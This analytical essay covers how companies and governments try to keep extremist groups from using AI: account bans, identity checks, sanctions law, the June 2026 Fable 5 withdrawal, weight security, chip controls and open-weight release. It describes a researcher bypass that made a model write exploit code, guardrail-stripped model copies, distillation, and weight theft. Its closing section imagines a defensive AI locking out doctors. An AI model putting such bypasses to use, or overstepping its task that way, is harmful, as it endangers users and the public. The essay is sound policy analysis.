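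Staff have to review the flags because dangerous users are so rare that even an accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are preparing violence. A detector that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to someone preparing violence. Real detectors are unlikely to be that accurate, because novelists, journalists and frightened people also write about violence.

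In June 2025, OpenAI's staff flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because the employees decided that the conversations did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat. In February 2026, the user killed eight people and then herself.

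She had also opened a second account, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), and OpenAI found it only after the police had named her. The company's monitoring had flagged her among an enormous number of users eight months before the attack, but the ban did not keep her off the service, and nobody outside the company learned of the warning in time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. The company now says its criteria for contacting the police allow for users who never mention a target, method or time.

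It is hard to know whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack. Police reports would probably do less against a group like Boko Haram, whose members live in places the police cannot easily reach. The main penalty for such a group may be losing its accounts, which matters less the faster its contacts can replace them.

A ban also cannot take back what a customer has already received. The Next Web describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the system ran on local models and was unaffected. Similarly, a group that has learned to fix a weapon keeps that knowledge after it is banned.

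### What companies report about extremist users

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users appealed 398,000 of those bans, and the company reversed 42,000, or about one appeal in ten. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for extremism. Even a separate figure would not include the extremists the company had missed.

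The companies' published case studies are mostly about misuse by people other than extremists. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons, but terrorism is not one of them. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). Its examples were authoritarian governments, scammers, hackers and covert influence campaigns.

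The closest case in Anthropic's report is a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code for rockets and missiles. The Next Web adds that the cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. It does not name the group behind the cell, but most of northern Yemen is controlled by the Houthi movement, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. The Houthis also run a government and an army, so even if the cell was theirs, the case would be little evidence of what a small extremist group can do.

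Extremists may be missing from these reports because they seldom use the services, because companies seldom detect them, or because companies classify them under other headings. Antonia Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members make it less likely that extremists seldom use the services. There is some support for the classification explanation. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that none of the main risk frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a distinct risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as possible users of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

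Companies could detect more by sharing information with each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that hostile users may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of it. Boko Haram's members named six chatbots. Anthropic and OpenAI share some information with other companies and the authorities, but decide case by case what to pass on.

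Nearly all the leading AI developers or their parent companies belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that runs a shared database of "hashes", or digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. Heath notes that this database helps companies recognise content, but not suspicious use of a model. A newly generated image won't match any stored fingerprint, and a conversation about repairing a rifle may contain no images to check. Heath proposes a dedicated system for companies to share signs of misuse. Such a system could also spread mistakes, since a researcher wrongly banned by one service might lose access to the others.

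### Sanctions and material-support law

American law gives companies a strong reason to close an extremist group's account once they know about it. It is a crime to knowingly give material support to an organisation on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, which includes Islamic State, al-Qaida and Boko Haram. Support can mean services, training or expert advice, so a chatbot subscription might well count. Anthropic's rules, which ConductAtlas reproduces, also forbid users to provide material support to violent extremists.

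Criminal law does little about customers whom a company has failed to recognise as extremists. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered whether social media companies had helped Islamic State commit an attack by letting its supporters use their platforms. It unanimously found that the victim's family had not shown enough to hold the companies liable. A court might take a different view of a company whose model had written the instructions for an attack, but no ruling has settled that question.

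Treasury sanctions are stricter because a company can face civil penalties for dealing with a sanctioned person even if it did not know who the customer was. Companies therefore have a reason to check customers' names against the official lists. Those lists include organisations, leaders and financiers, but not most of the people who might open an account for a group.

It is also unclear how far sanctions apply to a chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but that Congress has barred using the same sanctions powers to restrict "informational materials". A company could argue that a chatbot's text falls under that exception.

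The United States and EU countries can also use export controls to keep technology from terrorists, but Heath found no public case of a government doing so with an AI model. The United States did apply export controls to two models in June 2026, but for a different reason.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters on requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted defenders, as it had initially done with Mythos Preview.

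Releasing a model only to vetted users is the strictest control a company has. The company chooses who gets access, so it does not have to spot hostile customers among millions of strangers, and it is very unlikely to approve an extremist group. The remaining dangers are a dishonest employee at an approved organisation and stolen credentials. A company also cannot vet hundreds of millions of people, so it can restrict only a few products this way without giving up most of its business.

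On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), covered foreigners "wherever located", including those inside the United States, so it also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

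Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains why separating users would have been difficult. Many people reach a model through another company's software, which sends their requests automatically. Anthropic may know which company is paying but not which employee typed the question or that employee's nationality.

The government worried that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously.

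Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed nothing dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

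That test makes the order look excessive as a response to this bypass, although Anthropic ran the test and had a lot of money at stake. The government had a better argument for caution in general, since Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company had invited the order by promoting its product in those terms.

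On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

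By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

The government's legal authority remains doubtful. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from particular countries, and Harvard Law Review questions whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. The user never receives the weights, and earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

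Whatever the courts decide, the case showed that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers had no warning and usually no contractual remedy, and that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. In an emergency, this power could cut an extremist group off from a dangerous model. But it would also take the model away from people using it for defence, and the group could switch to another. In this case, Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed online throughout.

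### What stricter identity checks would cost

Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans in June if it had already verified every user's nationality. Extremists are harder to identify than foreigners, because a passport doesn't show whether its holder supports an extremist group. Checking every user's identity would still make it harder for extremists to open many accounts or return after a ban, and would give the police a name to investigate.

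Checking users' identities would create a large collection of identity documents linked to people's private questions. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, that it does not train models on them, and that it discloses them only to its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. But a government can use a legal demand to find its critics. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI companies gathering identity data on millions of users, and that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill over similar concerns in April 2026.

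Requiring identification would shut some people out altogether. Anthropic does not accept expired documents, photocopies or digital IDs, and hundreds of millions of people worldwide have no official identification. A refugee from Boko Haram's attacks is more likely to lack a valid passport than a foreign supporter who sets up accounts for the group.

Anthropic limits these drawbacks by checking only some users, for instance when they want particular capabilities. This is a sensible way to restrict access to a model's most dangerous abilities, but it might not affect Boko Haram, because much of the advice its former members described did not require a service's most advanced features.

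## Can access be denied once model weights are public or stolen?

An AI company can cut off a user by closing their account, but this doesn't work once the user has a copy of the model's weights. To stop extremist groups from running powerful models on their own machines, governments and companies have to keep the weights secret, keep the necessary chips away from the groups, or build models that stay safe even after someone modifies them.

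*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest case for doing all of these. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They write mainly about great powers, which they think can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so the three would rather limit what terrorists can do than try to deter them.

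Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced chips, help companies guard weights, and push developers to build in safeguards and check who their customers are. They expect each measure to fail sometimes and count on the others to catch what gets through. They concede that the plan is "not a permanent solution", but it would give governments time to protect critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

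### Chips and uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are physical objects that are hard to make and that inspectors can count. Hostile governments have also cooperated to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure the uranium and chemical weapons left poorly guarded in Russia. The researchers think China and the United States have the same reason to track chips.

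The comparison between chips and uranium works well for training a strong model, which takes thousands of chips, but much less well for running a model that someone else has trained. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one. But a hundredth of a data centre's chips can often run the same model for fewer users. People can also rent chips over the internet.

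Weights are even less like uranium. Nuclear inspectors can look for theft by checking whether any uranium is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original file in place. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and compare weights with secret information, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, which can't be made secret again once published.

### Guarding private weights

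RAND's study of weight security lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. It also defines five security levels, one for each level of attacker it describes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
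| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders, well-resourced terrorist organisations | Very few people with access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Steps towards cutting systems off from outside networks, government help |

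SL3 matters most for extremist groups. A company at SL2 may keep out a competent hacker but still have no good defence against an employee, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 addresses this risk by letting fewer people reach the weights and giving them software to use the model without copying it.

The hardware limit at SL4 works because the file is so large. If the only connection out of the storage system could carry one megabyte a second, a thief would need 16 days of uninterrupted copying to remove the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 in compressed form, and security staff would have those 16 days to notice.

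Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted RAND's levels to training methods, judge that a company could probably reach the third level and still work much like an ordinary business. They think the top two levels would disrupt research and might require government help. Protecting weights should be somewhat less disruptive than protecting training methods.

Companies reveal little about how well they do this. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much further behind. That was one specialist's informal judgement, and it is now a year and a half old. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic security standard that explicitly covers theft by terrorist organisations, criminal hackers and the company's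 own employees. Other developers have made no public commitment on security, according to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. The leaks that RAND counted happened in simpler ways. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

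More recently, International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) described a security test in which outside researchers from the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code. Code is much less useful to an extremist group than weights, and OpenAI may protect its weights far better. But the testers used a commercially available AI model, so this kind of hacking skill is becoming easier to buy.

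Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask companies to keep out the most capable states. They think doing so would take years and force American developers to remove many of their best researchers, because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise ranks protection against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. The lower target of keeping out terrorists and rogue employees is sensible, provided that any state that steals weights guards them well. Otherwise, extremists could get them from that state.

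Competitors can also copy many of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If a company did this and then published its own model, it would pass some of those abilities on to everyone. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore lists a model's outputs among the things a developer should protect. That is practical for a model that only the company's staff use, but less so for a commercial model, which has to give its customers answers.

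### Controlling the chips

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Hendrycks and colleagues propose extending these controls to keep a record of where every high-end chip is. A seller would name the buyer and any planned transfer, and trusted buyers would report each resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, where tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there. Inspectors would also confirm that chips declared obsolete by their owners had been destroyed.

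Such a system would have to overcome a large smuggling trade. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled chips, but even the lowest figure is about five times the number of chips in the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3.

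Chips could help inspectors by reporting their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer. With several servers, Hendrycks and colleagues expect to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. A chip could switch itself off if it was in a forbidden country or if its permission to run had not been renewed.

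This is precise enough to identify a country but not a group inside it. Sambisa Forest, long a Boko Haram stronghold, is about 60 kilometres from the city of Maiduguri, where a university or hospital might have a lawful use for the same chips. The permission system would work better there, because the authorities could disable particular chips after learning they were stolen.

The larger difficulty is that governments designed these controls for an opponent that needs many chips. If better enforcement stopped 95 per cent of smuggling on the scale Grunewald and Fist estimate, China would lose 133,000 chips a year, a serious setback for its developers. But the remaining 7,000 could still run Kimi K3 at about 290 separate sites, if each used the 24 chips described earlier. Smugglers with rich Chinese customers have little reason to risk terrorism charges for an order of 24 chips, so a group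 might still struggle to find a willing seller. It might do better buying through a front company in a country where the chips are legal.

A group could rent chips instead of buying them, for about $1,150 a day. It could use them from another country while they stayed at their recorded location in a lawful data centre. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Like identity checks on chatbot accounts, this would do little to stop a supporter with a valid passport.

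Some models need no controlled hardware. A model the size of Gemma 4 31B runs on a good gaming card, and no government could license every such card without treating millions of gamers as suspects.

Chip controls would still make it harder for a group to train a model, run the largest ones, or run hundreds of copies at once against many computer networks. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that connect only to approved partners, which could obstruct a model spread over three servers. These measures would do little to stop a commander from getting advice about a faulty weapon, because a single copy of a model on modest hardware can provide it.

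### Safeguards in published models

Users can cheaply strip the guardrails from a published model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of copies with the guardrails removed. Hosting sites can take these copies down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users but not a determined one who can find the file elsewhere.

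Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that do not depend on refusals. The most promising is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The researchers used automatic filters to remove such text, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

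The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 300 million tokens of relevant text and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as about ten times more effective than defences that developers add after training. But the models were small, and it is uncertain whether filtering would work as well on a frontier model, which is much better at working things out from general science. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since vaccine developers need some of the same biology.

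Filtering suits biological weapons because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and a model can do most jobs without it. It doesn't suit hacking, because a model that can find and fix flaws in software can also find flaws to exploit, and a developer cannot remove one skill while keeping the other. Former Boko Haram members described advice on conventional weapons, vehicles and tactics, which draws on ordinary mechanics, chemistry and military history. Filtering out all of that would make a model much worse.

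De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests publishing most of a model but giving only approved users the parts that enable particular high-risk abilities. He admits that this would be technically difficult. Developers do not know how to confine an ability like hacking to one removable part, and someone with the rest of the model might be able to train the ability back in.

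Hostile users can alter a published model, so testing only the released version will understate the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluators retrain a model for harmful purposes and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that even the altered versions stayed below its threshold for "high" capability. The Singapore Consensus also accepts that some models could be too dangerous to publish even with safeguards.

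*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for better ways to trace where published models go and how people modify them. Investigators could use such methods to identify the model behind propaganda or malicious code, but would seldom learn what a group's members privately ask a model running on a laptop in their camp.

### The dispute over open release

The dispute over whether developers should publish powerful models became public in July 2026, when a possible American ban on Chinese open-weight models alarmed much of the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose the ban. He shared an open letter that 235 companies signed, with OpenAI joining later, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Meta also signed, and its AI work is now led by Wang, the co-author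 of *Superintelligence Strategy*, though his paper would hold back only the most dangerous models.

The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published on its website, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. It adds that closed models can also be breached, and that relying on a few of them leaves critical technology with a handful of suppliers. Many of the signatories would profit from open release. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them.

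Their point about dependence is still strong. After Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, over 100 cybersecurity specialists protested that taking away the best defensive tools without good reason was dangerous, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many of them also regularly used open-source models, which no order to Anthropic could disable.

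Open models also matter to people whom large AI companies serve badly. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can adapt these models to minority languages and run them without sending private data to another country. For example, a Nigerian organisation could train an open model to recognise extremist propaganda in Kanuri, a language widely spoken where Boko Haram operates, and keep its informants' messages on its own computers.

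However, a developer can't undo a release, even by publishing a safer version, because a hostile user will keep the old one. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open model, without any company monitoring them, to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The letter's claim that openness helps defenders is also less convincing for harms that nobody can patch. A town can't counter a better bomb the way a software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it.

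A ban on Chinese models would be a poor way to keep them from extremists. American companies would obey it and lose access to the models, while an Islamic State supporter could still download them from a site abroad. Keeping new models from extremists would require persuading China to stop releasing them.

### How much one more release adds

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. But it advised the government to build the capacity to monitor risks and act later. NTIA reached its conclusion before open-weight models could carry out long cyberattacks, so it is weak support for leaving every release unrestricted now.

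Many specialists think a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. OpenAI used this reasoning when it decided to publish gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might add some biological risk, but not enough to make it substantially more dangerous than existing models.

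Withholding a model protects almost nobody if an equally capable one is already public. But models with similar test scores can need very different amounts of hardware, which matters to a small group. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, whereas R1-0528 and Kimi K2 need several. A model that is no more capable than its competitors can still add to the danger if many more people can afford to run it.

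Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose each new release raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by two percentage points over the best model already available. After ten releases, the chance has risen by 20 points, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit on what a published model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a limit, an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

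Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiered release, in which developers would publish weaker models freely, while more capable ones would have to meet stricter conditions. In the most sensitive fields, only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights, much as some medical databases are open only to approved researchers. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would help set the thresholds, which could rise as society became better prepared.

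This would improve on the present arrangement, in which developers follow no common standard. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's release, without comparable safety evaluations.

The tier for verified users is the weakest part of the proposal. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in this way, and one leak made the model public. For the most dangerous models, it would be safer to let approved users work with the weights on a computer the developer controls, so they never hold a copy. Tiered release also cannot apply to models that are already public. A group that has saved today's best open-weight model will keep it whatever rules governments adopt later, so those rules can deny the group only the abilities that model lacks.

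## Could the defenders' AI cancel out a hostile group's AI?

Once a group has downloaded a capable model, nobody can take it back, so people's safety depends on what defenders do. Optimists expect governments, companies and ordinary users to have so much more and better AI that the group's model would achieve little.

### Two early versions of the idea

In December 2015 Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI, then planned as a non-profit that would share its work with everyone. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed them for *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015) and asked whether this would empower Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films. Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit. Altman said that humanity keeps its bad members in check because most people are good, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop "the occasional bad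 actors" in the same way. Scott Alexander quotes this answer in his essay *Should AI Be Open?*.

Altman was arguing that widely shared AI is safer than a world in which one AI is vastly more powerful than all the others, because nothing could counteract that AI if Dr. Evil got hold of it. He could be right even if some attackers still got through when AI was widely shared.

Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, suggested a more specialised defence in a 2016 Facebook post, which Luke Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) reproduces in full. If someone built a malevolent general AI, LeCun wrote, others could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He argued that the narrow AI would win if both had equal computing resources, because it could devote all of them to that task while its opponent was also trying to take over the world. LeCun marked the post as not really serious,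 so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out plan.

Muehlhauser once directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He took the narrow AI as a joke and did not address it, but he objected to LeCun's suggestion that people were worried about malevolent AI. He said they worried that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would do damage in pursuing it, for example by seizing resources that people need.

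LeCun's picture of a hostile opponent fits an extremist group better than it fit the AI in that debate, because here the malevolence comes from the people using the AI. But an extremist group does not have to take over the world. It can concentrate on one poorly protected target, while defenders have to divide their attention among all the possible targets. The attacker would then have the advantage LeCun saw in having a single purpose.

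The defenders' AI could cancel out a hostile group's AI only if the defenders had more computing power, could turn it into protection, and put that protection in place before the attack. Their AI would also have to do what they intended.

### Who has the computing power

Defenders as a whole have far more computing capacity than a hostile group. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis alone has over 60,000 times the capacity a group would need to run Kimi K3, and even a rich group could not come close to matching it.

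But nearly all of that computing power serves the companies that own it and their customers. A data centre in Memphis protects a market in northeast Nigeria only if someone turns its output into something useful there, such as a warning that reaches the police in time. Altman's comparison with human society has the same weakness. Most people are good, but someone under attack needs help from people who are nearby and able to act.

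### When more investment helps the defender

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. It depends on who is fighting, how, and for what, so AI could make computer networks easier to defend while making crowds harder to protect. A common measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given defence. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is 3 to 1.

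Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides invest more, although many scholars have treated it as fixed for a given era of technology. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, a wall along half of a country's border does little good because an invader can go round it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

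Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. An attacker wants to find flaws that the defender has not found and fixed. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each searching at random, then on average:

flaws the attacker can use = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker will have about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker will have about 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to about 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. A defender with more computing power benefits sooner. If the defender finds 90 flaws while the attacker finds 10, the attacker will have only about one that the defender missed.

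The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search, but in practice they do, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. That could well happen if the attacker uses an older AI model similar to one the defender has already used.

They describe four conditions that together produce this pattern:

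- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails only if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably could not cover every point, because interceptors would get in one another's way. If both sides kept adding missiles, more of the attacker's would hit their targets.

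Garfinkel and Dafoe leave terrorism to future work, but their conditions suggest that some targets will be harder to defend than others. A country has too many markets, buses and places of worship to protect every one fully, and an attacker who finds one well guarded can go to another. Air travel is easier to protect because passengers pass through a limited number of airports. More computing power does not reduce the number of places that need guarding, although it might help the police find attackers before they strike.

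### One success in many attempts

In 1984 the Irish Republican Army bombed a hotel in Brighton but failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. It said afterwards that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. A simple model shows how much this can matter. If an attacker makes n attempts and defenders stop each one with probability p, then:

chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − pⁿ

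To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping every attempt, defenders need p to be at least 0.9^(1/n).

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if defenders stop 99% | Share defenders must stop for a 90% chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 98.95% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.89% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.99% |

If the number of attempts grows tenfold, defenders have to cut the share they miss to about a tenth of what it was to keep the number of successful attacks from rising. AI could enormously increase the number of attempts that involve only sending a message or running an automated attack on a network. It does much less to increase the number of bombings, which still need materials and someone willing to carry them out.

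The model makes defence look harder than it often is, because it assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attackers. If the police arrest a cell after its first failure, the cell gets only one attempt, and stopping 99 per cent of attempts is a very good defence. Attempts are also seldom independent. A filter that recognises one fraudulent message will probably catch a thousand near-copies, but if it misses the first, it may miss them all.

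Another problem is that the model gives defenders only one chance to stop each attempt. AISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack with 32 steps and no defenders. If defenders had a 20 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, the attacker's chance of completing all 32 would be 0.8³², or about 0.08 per cent. Those defenders would stop about 99.92 per cent of attempts, enough to meet the table's standard for 100 attempts. They would have far fewer chances to stop someone from driving a car into a crowd.

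### Whether the defence arrives in time

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly. He worried most about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal-like intelligence to far beyond human ability within perhaps a month. Giving everyone their own AI would then achieve little, because it would soon be too late for anyone to use it.

AI has improved very quickly since he wrote, but this has taken years, and companies and governments have been able to test each generation of models before the next. For defence against extremists, the delay between the best closed models and open-weight ones matters more. That delay is now about three to seven months, and a defence has to be working by the time the open-weight models catch up.

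*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to use this lag for defence. If the best models can find and fix flaws before cheaper models can exploit them, defenders gain an advantage even though attackers will eventually have the same ability. The paper also recommends staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start of about five months.

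A browser maker can fix a flaw and send the update to its users within five months, but replacing old equipment in every hospital takes much longer. Defenders can start earlier if they see a danger coming. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread.

Bernardi and colleagues admit that societies often adapt slowly even when the danger is well known. Effective measures to reduce smoking came decades after the discovery that it was harmful. People first have to agree that a danger is real, and then institutions need money and skilled staff to respond. Governments may also have to coordinate. Better AI could speed up some of the technical work, but legislatures would still have to approve the funding.

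### Whether defenders can rely on their own AI

Levy's question about Dr. Evil assumed that whoever had a powerful AI could control it. Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong worry, because it was more likely that nobody would control the first superintelligence. He joked that people should weep with joy if Dr. Evil managed to control it. He imagined a race between a careful Dr. Good and a Dr. Amoral who would switch on a superhuman AI without checking that it was safe. If Dr. Good published his research while he was still testing, Dr. Amoral could use it to finish first.

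Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, makes a similar point in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He responds to the hope that good AIs will defeat bad ones by arguing that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the AI will behave well. Muehlhauser's point about harmless-sounding goals applies to defensive AI too. An AI told to keep intruders out of a hospital's network might do so by locking out the doctors.

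Defensive AI can still be useful if defenders test it, limit what it may do without approval and keep people in charge of serious decisions. But each human check takes time, and an attacker who does not care about accidents can skip them. Defenders therefore use some of their advantage in computing power to make sure their own systems are safe.

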